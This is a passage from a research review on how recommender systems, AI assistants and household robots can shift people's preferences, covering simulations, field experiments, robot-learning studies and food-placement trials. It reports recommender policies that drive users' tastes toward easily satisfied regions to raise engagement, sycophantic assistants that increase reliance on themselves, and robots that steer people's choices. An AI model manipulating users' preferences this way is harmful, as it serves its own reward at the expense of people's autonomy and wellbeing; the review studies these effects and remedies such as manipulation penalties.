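|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users' preferences away from where they started and concentrating them in one region of the circle. The combined value of the items users picked was close to zero (−0.08) under their initial preferences, and negative under the preferences they would have had with a random feed. With the penalty, the value under initial preferences rose to 6.21.

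The myopic policy moved users the same way, only less far, although it had nothing to gain from their future preferences.

The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would. However, part of the 7.49 exists only because the policy moved users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and the penalty is designed to remove some of that engagement. Engagement under the penalised policy is about 8% lower than under the unpenalised myopic policy, which is closer to how many older recommenders worked.

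The summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised policies were trained to maximise that sum, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked. It isn't independent evidence that users were better off. The separate columns are more informative. Oddly, under the penalised long-horizon policy, users' picks were worth more by their initial preferences (6.21) than by the preferences they actually had (5.28), which makes $D$ negative. A likely reason is that users' tastes still scattered somewhat while the policy kept serving content suited to their initial tastes. This would be a mild case of the problem with the "initial reward" objective.

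A real company wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the experiment, training the recommender on the learned user model instead of the simulated users. They then tested the resulting policies on the simulated users themselves. The penalty raised the summed score from 3.36 to 15.52, and engagement fell by only 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. So the method still worked when the recommender relied on estimated preferences.

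The estimates were less reliable for detecting harmful policies. For the unpenalised policy trained this way, the learned model estimated the value under natural preferences at 1.48, when it was −1.83, and the summed score at 7.17, when it was 3.36. The model still scored each penalised policy above its unpenalised counterpart, so a company could use it to compare two candidates. But a company that checked a single recommender against a fixed threshold could have greatly underestimated the harm.

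### Assumptions behind the result

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate. The result shows that such a learner can find the incentive and that a penalty can counter it. It does not measure how strong the incentive is on any real platform, or how easily real people's tastes change.

The method also needs a correct choice model, which it had in the main experiments. When the researchers used the wrong values of $\beta$ around the circle, the network's estimates of preferences stayed close to the best possible ones, but larger errors made the results worse. A wrong choice model also tended to predict picks less accurately. A company can observe picks, so it could treat poor predictions as a warning sign.

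That check fails when two explanations predict the same choices. In the teapot example, raising the effort of reaching the tea by 2 gives tea on 27% of mornings, and so does lowering its utility by 2. Observing more breakfasts would not distinguish the two without some knowledge of the shelf. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences can fit the same choices, but found that this caused no trouble in their simulation. A recommender can account for the available options because it assembled the slate itself and has an exact record of it. A robot has a record of which shelf the teapot is on, but not of how hard that shelf is to reach for someone with a bad shoulder.

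A choice model that predicts every click may still misrepresent what people value. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X with what those users said they valued. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for people's stated values. Carroll and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their vectors represent whatever drives behaviour at the moment and don't capture long-term preferences well.

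The natural baseline is also hard to justify outside the simulation. On the circle, a random feed wasn't neutral, since most users drifted towards the easy spot at 80°. The researchers could call that drift natural because they had written the rules that produced it. On a video platform, a random feed would mostly show a person videos that don't interest her, in languages she may not speak. She might well close the app, and it's hard to see why the tastes she formed before then should count as the ones she would have developed by herself.

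### Experiments on real users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have on preferences in practice, though there was already laboratory evidence of some influence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In two of them, people saw a system's rating for a television programme, watched the programme, and then rated it themselves. The third looked more closely at the effect within individual participants. People's ratings moved towards the system's rating, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so seeing a number beforehand doesn't fully explain it.

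This is a problem for any system that learns from ratings, because its predictions help produce the ratings that seem to confirm them. But people in the television experiments gave their ratings straight after watching, so the experiments don't show that anyone wanted different programmes the following week.

(The phrase "preference drift" has since acquired an unrelated meaning. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, use it for changes in a language model's recommendations when the prompt mentions a user's age or gender. The users themselves don't change.)

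Most larger experiments have looked at political attitudes, which a feed might change but which are not quite preferences. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, participants chose what to watch from four recommendations at a time. For some people, three of the four shared the political slant of the last video, while others got an even split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their views on gun control or the minimum wage. Each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments did not test the effect of months of slanted recommendations.

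Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer test on a live platform. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties didn't change.

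Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, and their views were much the same after seven weeks. A large 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, and found no detectable change in political attitudes. The experiment on X suggests that the algorithm may have already changed people's attitudes and that removing it didn't undo the change, although many people took the 2023 result as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics.

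Part of the explanation is that people started to follow conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed, and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The algorithm had in effect rearranged their surroundings, and the changes remained without it, as they would in a rearranged kitchen.

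A restored-layout test would have turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, and removed the accounts they had followed while it was on. Gauthier and colleagues instead compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and they acknowledge that personality differences between the groups could explain some of the asymmetry. Engagement rose, but the change in attitudes could have been a side effect, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because users with changed attitudes would engage more.

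### When the system changes and the user may not

Lasting changes in behaviour can also come from what a recommender has learned. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform boosted short clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. The boost applied only between one and five in the morning and stopped for each user after they had seen one clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not.

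Late-night use in the eligible group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher than in the other group eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues argue that some users already liked celebrity content more than the recommender had estimated, and that their response to the clip led the system to show them more. Someone who saw only the viewing times might conclude instead that the clips had given people a taste for staying up.

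To test this, the researchers split viewing into how often the system recommended each type of video and how often users watched what it recommended. Recommendations shifted towards the types of video that celebrity fans also tended to see, as expected if the system had updated its model of these users. Users also became more likely to watch what they were shown, but that increase was spread across almost all types of video and didn't follow the same pattern. The researchers attributed it to better matching. They can't fully rule out that the clips changed how users felt about the platform, although viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed didn't control, stayed the same.

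A month of coffee drinking in the teapot household would be just as ambiguous if the robot had responded to the first few cups by stocking more pods.

Randomly varying what people see helps separate these explanations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment that did this with about a million users in each of eight groups. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly selected other titles. The researchers used the results to check whether their model had correctly estimated how much prominence alone affects viewing. Inferring tastes from a choice model requires such an estimate, but the estimate doesn't measure whether five weeks of extra prominence changed what people liked.

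Companies could run similar trials to find out whether a new recommender shifts preferences, but *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that the measured effect can differ from what would happen if everyone got the new system. A trial usually gives the new system to a small share of users while the old one serves everyone else, so the old system still shapes which content is popular, what creators make and what data future models learn from.

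### Experiments with AI assistants

Some of the most direct evidence on how people's wants change now comes from conversations with AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, and afterwards asked which they would choose in future.

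Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to it made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whether or not they had wanted one. In another study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were about personal matters.

This resembles the teapot case more closely than the studies of feeds do. People got an option they hadn't asked for, and some of them then wanted it more. They may have learned that the AI was kinder or less awkward to talk to than they had expected. If so, they may want the same kind of support as before but have a new belief about where to find it. That new belief would look the same as a new taste in a record of choices, so a penalty based on choices would treat both alike.

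Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied an assistant's manner rather than its presence. They followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views (the sycophantic version), stayed neutral or challenged them, and others had no AI conversations. People with the sycophantic AI ended up nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral AI, a small effect ($d = 0.19$). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of seven, though they spent as much time with other people.

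In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that trained its assistant on such choices would have a reason to make it more affirming, and the three-week study suggests that a more affirming assistant would also make people somewhat more inclined to turn to it.

People's preference for affirming AI may have a limit. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that people disliked models that were more sycophantic than the ones companies already offered, and that current models weren't sycophantic enough to polarise people's decisions. This is compatible with the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues, because they compared their affirming AI with one instructed to stay impartial, while the other experiment started from ordinary commercial models. People may like roughly the amount of affirmation they already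 get. The researchers set the assistant's style in both experiments, so neither tested whether an assistant trained on users' approval would become more affirming because of how affirmation affects users' later preferences.

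## Robot experiments: learning from layouts and changing layouts

A tidying robot can learn about its user from where she keeps her things, as well as from the kinds of evidence a chat assistant uses, such as what she types and which answers she likes. Researchers have built several systems that infer preferences from the layout of a room, since few people want to tell a robot where each of several hundred objects belongs. But the robot also changes the layout when it tidies, so it can end up learning from its own work.

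### Learning where things go

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) introduced NeatNet, an early system for learning people's preferences from how they arrange objects. The researchers had 75 people arrange dining tables, desks and simple shapes in a web simulator. One neural network compressed each person's arrangements into a short list of numbers, called a preference vector, and another used the vector to predict where that person would put each object. Because the vector is short, it has to capture habits that affect many objects at once. For the dining table, the vectors of left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

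Eight people whose arrangements weren't in the training data then rated the results. They gave NeatNet's versions of their layouts 8.76 out of 10 on average, slightly more than the 8.51 they gave their own. Kapelyukh and Johns attribute this to people placing things imprecisely, which the network corrects using other users' arrangements of the same objects. The difference is small and there were few raters, but the ratings show that people may be happy with a layout they didn't choose.

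*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces a larger benchmark called PARSEC. Its 432 arrangements come from 72 people, who each put away six sets of objects in one place, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. For each arrangement, the benchmark records which surface each object sits on. A system is given a person's earlier arrangements and a partly filled scene, and has to place the remaining objects.

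The researchers' own system, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to write rules that describe each earlier arrangement. It then merges the rules into one summary, which can list several acceptable places for the same object. Finally, it puts the new objects where they fit both the summary and the current scene. It chose the same surface as the person for 59% of objects, the best result of seven systems. Systems that used only the earlier arrangements or only the current scene reached at most 44%.

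Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, tried to make the reasons for a layout explicit. They asked 63 people to arrange kitchens and living rooms online and to rate statements about how they had decided. The ratings supported four constructs:

- Spatial practicality means putting things where they fit best in the room.
- Habitual convenience means keeping frequently used things within easy reach.
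- Semantic coherence means grouping things that people use together.
- Commonsense appropriateness means putting things where most people would expect them.

The researchers wrote a score between 0 and 1 for each construct. Two of the scores matter most here:

$$f_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1+\lVert v_i - v_i^{\star}\rVert} \qquad f_{\text{habitual}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{u_i}{u_{\max}} - \alpha_j\right)^2$$

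Here $v_i$ is an object's position and $v_i^{\star}$ is its preferred position, inferred from earlier arrangements. $u_i$ is how often the person uses the object, $u_{\max}$ is how often they use the most-used object, and $\alpha_j$ is the accessibility, from 0 to 1, of the place where object $i$ sits. The spatial score rises as objects get closer to their earlier positions, and the habitual score rises as accessibility matches use more closely.

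A planner then searches for the layout with the highest weighted sum of the four scores, using weights from the person's questionnaire. Fashae and colleagues tested it on four people with different priorities, and it put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the person had put them. The participants' layouts had little in common, with an average overlap between pairs of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some personalisation is clearly necessary.

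### When a robot learns from its own placements

Suppose a woman keeps her mug on shelf A, but her robot puts it on shelf B every night for ten nights. She moves it back to A three times. If the robot counts where the mug ended up each night, it will get seven for B and three for A and estimate a 70% preference for B, even though she chose A every time she placed the mug herself.

The robot can make this error without a strategy or even a reward. In Carroll and colleagues' models, a system influences someone because it gains by doing so, whereas this robot is only counting and gains nothing from shelf B. The household can still change, because the robot will keep using B and the woman may get used to it.

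How long the error lasts depends on how the robot uses its log. If it always picks the shelf with the most entries, B will tend to stay ahead as long as she corrects fewer than half of its placements. If she corrects 30% of them, the robot would probably never switch. If it instead picks each shelf in proportion to its entries, and she leaves the mug alone whenever it is on A, the estimate improves, but B's expected share takes about three more months of nightly tidying to fall from 70% to 35%.

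Someone who prefers A could easily leave seven misplacements uncorrected, because moving a mug takes effort and the wrong shelf does little harm. In a separate part of the PARSEC study, 108 online raters compared layouts that different systems produced for the same person. They accepted most differences in placement but objected when irrelevant items took up the easiest surfaces to reach. So an uncorrected placement is decent evidence that she finds shelf B acceptable, but weak evidence that she wants the mug there.

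A choice model that accounts for this effort leads to the opposite conclusion from the same log. Suppose, using invented rates, that a person who prefers A moves the mug back there on 30% of nights, while someone happy with B moves it to A on only 2%, perhaps because she happened to be standing nearby. Three moves in ten nights would then be about 320 times more likely from the person who prefers A.

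Recording who moved the mug would also fix this error, but not a related one in the habitual score. In the teapot example, the woman makes tea on 73% of mornings when the pot is beside the kettle, more often than she makes coffee, so $u_i/u_{\max}$ is 1 for the pot. If the counter has an accessibility of 1 and the high shelf 0.2, the pot's squared mismatch is 0 on the counter and 0.64 on the shelf, so the score favours the counter, as it should.

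Now the robot puts the pot on the high shelf anyway. Tea falls to 27% of mornings and coffee rises to 73%, so $u_i/u_{\max}$ for the pot drops to 0.37. The mismatch becomes 0.40 on the counter and 0.03 on the shelf. A planner that updated its usage figures would keep the pot on the shelf, although the woman likes tea as much as ever. A perfect record of who moved what wouldn't help, because she does use the pot less.

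Fashae and colleagues' experiment couldn't go wrong in this way because they estimated preferred positions, use and accessibility from the participants' first arrangements and held those estimates constant while the planner worked. But a robot that stays in a home for years has to update such estimates, or it will keep serving the household as it was in the first week.

### Whether current systems separate the two

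PARSEC's pairs record what is on each surface but not who put it there. This isn't a problem in the benchmark, because people placed all the objects. In a home, though, the "current scene" would include objects the robot itself had placed from the second night onwards. Ramachandruni and Chernova also report that misplaced objects in earlier arrangements, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, can mislead ContextSortLM.

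Collin and Ayub point out in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) that earlier methods typically assume objects already in the room are in the right place. Their benchmark drops this assumption. A language model generated its layouts, and 1,992 of its 5,784 test cases contain errors, including deliberately misplaced objects. Tests like these should produce robots that handle misplaced objects better. But a robot that puts the mug on B every night creates a regular pattern, and a system that has learned to ignore outliers might treat the woman's three corrections as outliers and discard them.

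Other designs avoid the problem by learning from something other than where objects are left. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), the robot first puts an object in a preset place without knowing the resident's preference. The resident corrects it through a human expert or a voice agent, and the system stores the correction as a position relative to two other objects. When the researchers rearranged those two objects, the robot had to apply the stored relation to their new positions. The system therefore learns the resident's preference from the correction, not from the robot's first placement.

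A robot can also learn by asking questions. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that watches through the user's smart glasses and asks about objects as she handles them, such as whose cup this is and where it usually goes. Of the 18 people who tested it in a simulated home, 11 preferred it both to answering questions after the task and to deciding for themselves what to teach. Some found the questions disruptive. The wording of the questions also matters. If a robot has kept a cup on shelf B for six months, a user asked where it usually goes can truthfully answer "shelf B", but she might answer differently if asked where she would like it to go.

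Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, make the separation most explicit. Their model of a household writes the person's actions and the robot's actions as separate sequences, and compares what happened with what would have happened if the person had been alone. They score a robot by

$$\Delta V - \Delta C$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in the value of the goals that people achieve and $\Delta C$ is the change in total effort, both relative to the home without the robot. If the robot puts something in the wrong place, the work of putting it back counts against it. If the tea drinker gives up on tea, the lost tea counts too, provided that someone knows what it was worth to her.

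The baseline in this comparison is much like the "natural" preferences in the recommender simulation, but it tracks goals and effort rather than tastes. Patel and Chernova also replaced the usual fixed recordings of human behaviour with a person simulated by a language model, who adapts to what the robot does. Methods that had looked good on the recordings did far worse with the simulated person, and in some cases made more work than they saved. Real households might adapt differently, but the result is a good reason to distrust any tidying score that assumes people won't change their behaviour.

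### Changing a workspace to make people predictable

*Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Luebbers and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that changes people's behaviour on purpose, whereas the mug robot does so by accident. A robot that shares a table with someone has to guess which object she is reaching for, so that it doesn't reach for the same one. The team rearranged the table to make people's movements easier to predict, while most researchers try to improve the robot's guess.

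The system first needs a way to turn part of a movement into a guess. If a hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the probability that it is heading for goal $G$ is

$$\Pr(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C(\xi_{S\to Q}) - C(\xi^{*}_{Q\to G})\right)}{\exp\left(-C(\xi^{*}_{S\to G})\right)}$$

where $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the path so far, $\xi^{*}$ is the cheapest path between two points, and $C$ is the cost of a path. The formula measures how much of a detour the movement would be if the person wanted $G$. Suppose the path so far is the most direct route to a blue cube, but would be a detour of one unit on the way to a red cube. Then the probabilities are 73% for blue and 27% for red. A barrier between the cubes that increased the detour to three units would make them 95% and 5%.

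If the top guess is correct, the legibility score for a goal is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so the barrier in this example raises it from 0.46 to 0.91. If the top guess is wrong, the score is a penalty that grows with the length of the path. The system adds up these scores across every goal the person could sensibly have at each stage of the task and every order in which she could do the steps.

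There are far too many layouts to check, so the system uses a search method called MAP-Elites. It sorts layouts by features such as the number of barriers and the order of the objects, and keeps the best one found for each combination. In the online experiment, it started with 1,000 random layouts. It then repeatedly took a saved layout, tried small changes such as swapping two objects or adding a barrier, and kept any change that raised the score. Saving many different layouts makes the search less likely to get stuck on a mediocre one.

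In the online experiment, 20 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played a version of Overcooked, the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues also used for their blocking example. Each person played alone and made three soups in each of four kitchens: one with a typical random layout, one that minimised walking, one that maximised legibility, and one that balanced walking and legibility. The researchers then tested how well a program could predict where each player was going. At almost every stage of a movement, the program was at least as accurate in the legible kitchen as in any other. It was less accurate there only about 30% of the way through, because the score penalises late mistakes more than early ones.

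The most legible kitchen layout was chosen without considering how far people had to walk. A robot that arranges a home to improve its own predictions could likewise make things harder to reach if its objective includes no penalty for doing so.

In the tabletop study, 12 people took turns with a robot arm to move cubes into a set pattern. The system could rearrange the cubes and project virtual barriers that participants saw through an augmented-reality headset. Each person made eight recorded reaches in each of four set-ups. The table shows how much their hand movements varied, measured by the trace of the covariance matrix (the sum of the variances in the two directions along the tabletop).

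| Set-up | Spread of hand motion | Change from sorted cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes sorted by colour and shape | 7.12 × 10⁻³ | – |
| Cubes rearranged | 5.90 × 10⁻³ | −17% |
| Barriers added | 3.90 × 10⁻³ | −45% |
| Cubes rearranged and barriers added | 2.77 × 10⁻³ | −61% |

With both changes, the prediction program reached about 90% accuracy using only half of the training data. The figure for rearranged cubes alone is the most relevant to homes, because a tidying robot can move objects but can't project barriers for people who aren't wearing headsets. Rearranging the cubes alone had a fairly small effect. Real obstacles, such as a laundry basket in a doorway, could partly replace the projected barriers.

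These experiments measured how people moved, not what they wanted. Participants could reach for any cube the task allowed and could change their minds on the way. The legibility score counts every available goal equally, so the system wouldn't score higher by discouraging people from choosing a particular cube, such as the red one.

A score based on how often the robot guesses correctly would be different, because the robot would gain from the change in the person's preferences. In the teapot example, a robot that always guesses the more common drink is right on 73% of mornings when the pot is beside the kettle and it guesses tea. It is right equally often at first when the pot is on the high shelf and it guesses coffee, so moving the pot doesn't immediately raise its score. But once habit has reduced tea to 8% of mornings, the robot is right on 92%. The simulated recommender gained in much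 the same way by moving users to where their choices were more predictable.

Tung and colleagues ask whether people would still need the barriers after many sessions or would learn to move legibly without them. A restored-layout test addresses this question and would be easy to run on a tabletop. After some weeks of practice, the researchers could switch off the barriers and see whether people still took the longer way round. Tung and colleagues also ask whether complicated layouts make the task more mentally tiring.

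An earlier proposal for the same project, *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* by Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2023), states the purpose more bluntly, describing the barriers as forcing people to move in legible ways. It also cites research on a program that suggested where to put furniture so that a cleaning robot could cover more of the floor. The robot's performance measure thus helped determine the room's layout, although a person still had to agree and move the furniture.

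### Influence that wears off

If people adapt to whatever a robot does, its influence might not last long enough to matter. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. They define a robot as influencing a person when its new policy earns it a higher expected reward than its old one and the person behaves differently in response. A robot that makes coffee more reliably than tea therefore influences the tea drinker as soon as the high shelf leads her to choose coffee more often, even before her preferences change. A robot rewarded only for guessing her drink would meet the definition later, once habit had changed her preferences. The robot with the mug doesn't meet it because its expected reward doesn't increase.

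Robots that influence people usually rely on a fixed model of how a person responds. For example, a self-driving car's model might predict that a driver will always slow down when the car pulls in front of her, because slowing down is her best response. Sagheb and colleagues gave a simulated car this kind of model and a reward for slowing down the human driver without crashing. The drivers earned points for making progress. Each participant met the car 36 times, split equally among a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

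The car's influence faded over repeated encounters. The 45 online participants, who chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, passed more often in their last encounters than in their first. Their choices didn't clearly change at the roundabout, because they had rarely yielded there to begin with. The 10 people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals also got further by the end. They had practised without the robot car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change. More likely, they had learned what the car would do and stopped giving way to it.

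The researchers' remedy is to model how people adapt. Their model gives the person a current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively, and a set of rules $\phi$ for changing strategy in response to the robot:

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t) \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the road, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the human's actions. The function $g_s$ describes a driver who turns cautious after a car cuts in, and $g_l$ describes one who stops reacting this way after the tenth time. The robot can't observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it estimates both from the driver's actions and picks the actions that should bring it the most reward over the whole series of encounters.

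Sagheb and colleagues class the DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues among the models that allow a person to change but keep the rule of change fixed. (A DR-MDP could handle changing rules if its designers included $\phi$ in the person's evaluative state.)

They tested the remedy on people in two studies. In one, 11 participants crossed a room while a drone flew across their path, 25 times with each of two controllers. With the fixed-model controller, the drone always gave way at the same distance. With the new controller, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late, so that people couldn't infer its objective. The drone spent significantly less time backing away from people with the new controller. With the fixed model, it backed away somewhat more in later crossings than in earlier ones, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

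In the other study, 20 people drove alongside a simulated car for 180 trials each, 60 with each of three controllers. By the end, only the controller that modelled adaptation still slowed people down on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. Adding random noise to the fixed-model controller did not preserve its influence, so erratic driving alone wasn't enough. Participants rated the successful car as harder to predict than the others and said they had changed their own driving more because of it.

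A simulation in the same paper is closer to household choices. A robot arm earned a reward when it and a simulated person reached for the same one of three objects. Over 100 rounds, the version that modelled adaptation got the person to choose the robot's preferred object more often than a rival method did. The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated people changed their targets, so the result shows that a robot can steer people in this way if they follow learnable rules. It doesn't show how easily a robot could steer real people.

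"Long-term" in these studies means dozens of encounters. In the 180-trial driving study, each trial began as soon as the previous one ended. Nobody tested whether people drove differently the next day, or whether they had come to prefer driving defensively.

### Whether the effect of furniture would fade

The car's influence depended on what drivers believed it would do, so the manoeuvre stopped working once they learned that they could pass or avoid it. A high shelf's influence doesn't depend on belief in the same way, because the tea drinker still needs the step stool to reach the pot even if they understand exactly why it is up there.

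She might get faster at fetching the pot, which would reduce the access cost. But if practice cut that cost from 2 to 1 in the teapot model, she would make tea on 50% of mornings, still well below the 73% when the pot was beside the kettle. To escape the effect completely, she has to change the layout or the robot's instructions. She could leave the pot on the counter, buy a second one or tell the robot not to touch it.

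The drivers had good reasons to resist, because they could see their score and could often pass the car just by accelerating. At home the stakes are lower and resistance can be more tedious. If the robot returns the pot to the shelf every night, taking it down helps only with that morning's tea unless the robot learns from it. A robot that counts where objects are left may not learn from it, as the mug example shows. People would probably adapt more easily to a robot whose behaviour they understand, which is one reason to welcome displays like the one Sunday added to show Memo's current task. The remedy in the drone study instead kept people unsure what to expect.

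Repetition might even strengthen a layout's effect. The drivers learned more about the car with each encounter, which helped them resist it, whereas the tea drinker gets more practice at making coffee in that kitchen every morning they have it.

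## Controlled trials of object placement

The trials most similar to the example of the teapot on the high shelf involve food. Since the 1970s, researchers have moved snacks and meals around laboratories, offices and canteens and counted what people took. Most of these trials show whether moving food changes what people choose, but only a few show whether the change lasts after the researchers move the food back.

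### Distance and what people take

Bucher, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Nudging consumers towards healthier choices*, reviewed 18 studies that changed either how far away food was or the order in which people encountered it. In 16 of them, people shifted towards the healthier food. The designs varied too much to calculate an average effect, and Bucher and colleagues rated only one study as good quality. That study came from the only article whose studies found no effect, possibly because they moved snacks only slightly and kept everything within reach.

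In *Altering the availability or proximity of food, alcohol, and tobacco products*, Hollands, Carter and colleagues (2019) pooled 12 randomised studies of distance, with 1,098 participants in total, and found that people ate less of a food when it was farther away. The average difference was 0.60 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.84). For a 200-calorie snack, that is about 38 fewer calories, using the review's own figure for how much people vary. Across the studies that varied distance, the farthest position ranged from 70 centimetres to 12 metres.

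Hollands and colleagues rated the certainty of this estimate as low, which in their grading system means the true effect may well be substantially different. The effect was larger at greater distances, as we'd expect if effort is the cause, but it was also larger in studies with a high risk of bias and in studies where people had no other food to choose.

Very few of the studies lasted long enough to resemble life in a home. For example, in *Objective quantification of the food proximity effect*, Langlet, Fagerberg and colleagues (2017) gave 41 Swedish high-school students an hour with grapes, chocolate and crackers, either close by or six metres away. Only four of the 18 proximity studies in the review by Hollands and colleagues exposed people to the new position for more than a day. Two of those also changed how the food looked or added signs. The other two moved chocolates around offices,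 and Brian Wansink co-wrote both. Cornell University concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted many of his papers. Hollands and colleagues had to estimate the standard deviations for both office studies, and they left a third Wansink study out of the average because they could not obtain the raw data.

In a more recent paper, *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions*, Jostock, Biggs and colleagues (2025) went through 31 reviews and found 16 comparisons of near and far food that measured how much people ate. Eight favoured the healthier outcome and eight showed no effect, which is less consistent than the average suggests. Small trials often miss real effects, so these results are compatible with a moderate average effect.

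In a home, people nearly always have an alternative within reach. Hunter, Hollands and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of distance when two foods are available in *Impact of proximity of healthier versus less healthy foods on intake*. They put 248 people under mental load, to limit their self-control, and placed raisins and M&Ms each either 20 or 70 centimetres away. They expected people to be more likely to eat raisins when the M&Ms were far away, but the results didn't support this. In an older canteen study that Bucher and colleagues describe, however, diners took fewer potato crisps and more of the starchy foods that were still close after the canteen moved the crisps farther away.

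The tea drinker is probably more like the canteen diners than like the laboratory participants. Someone in a laboratory can choose not to eat from either bowl, but the tea drinker wants a hot drink at breakfast, so when she doesn't have tea, she usually has coffee.

### Vegetarian lunches in two colleges

*Order of meals at the counter and distance between options*, by Garnett, Marteau and colleagues, reports one of the largest placement trials, which covered 105,143 meals in two Cambridge college cafeterias. The researchers alternated whether the vegetarian or the meat dish stood nearest the entrance. In the first college, where the dishes were 85 centimetres apart, the order made no clear difference. In the second, where they were 181 centimetres apart, vegetarian sales rose when the vegetarian dish came first.

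The researchers suspected that the distance explained the difference, so they rearranged the second cafeteria to bring the dishes within 67 centimetres of each other and repeated the trial. The percentages below are estimates from a model that adjusts for factors such as day of the week and temperature.

| College and distance | Order swapped | Vegetarian share, meat first | Vegetarian share, vegetarian first | Difference (percentage points) |
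|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 85 cm | Weekly | 17.5% | 15.7% | −1.8 (not significant) |
| Second, 181 cm | Weekly | 18.2% | 22.8% | +4.6 |
| Second, 181 cm | Monthly | 15.6% | 21.8% | +6.2 |
| Second, 67 cm | Weekly | 22.7% | 18.5% | −4.2 |
| Second, 67 cm | Monthly | 17.9% | 18.5% | +0.6 (not significant) |

In the weekly trial with the dishes close together, putting the vegetarian dish first reduced its sales instead of increasing them. The drop came entirely from lunchtimes, and Garnett and colleagues couldn't explain why it disappeared when they swapped the order monthly. They had no data on individual diners, so they had to treat each meal as a separate choice, although many students ate there repeatedly. That makes the significance tests less reliable, including the one for the drop in sales.

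The effect at 181 centimetres was at least as large with monthly swaps as with weekly ones, so diners didn't seem to get used to the order within a month. The monthly figures also show no sign that tastes changed. If a vegetarian-first month had given students a lasting taste for vegetarian food, they should have bought more of it in the following meat-first month, narrowing the gap in vegetarian sales between the two. This evidence is weak, because the weekly and monthly trials took place in different terms and the cafeteria's customers may have changed.

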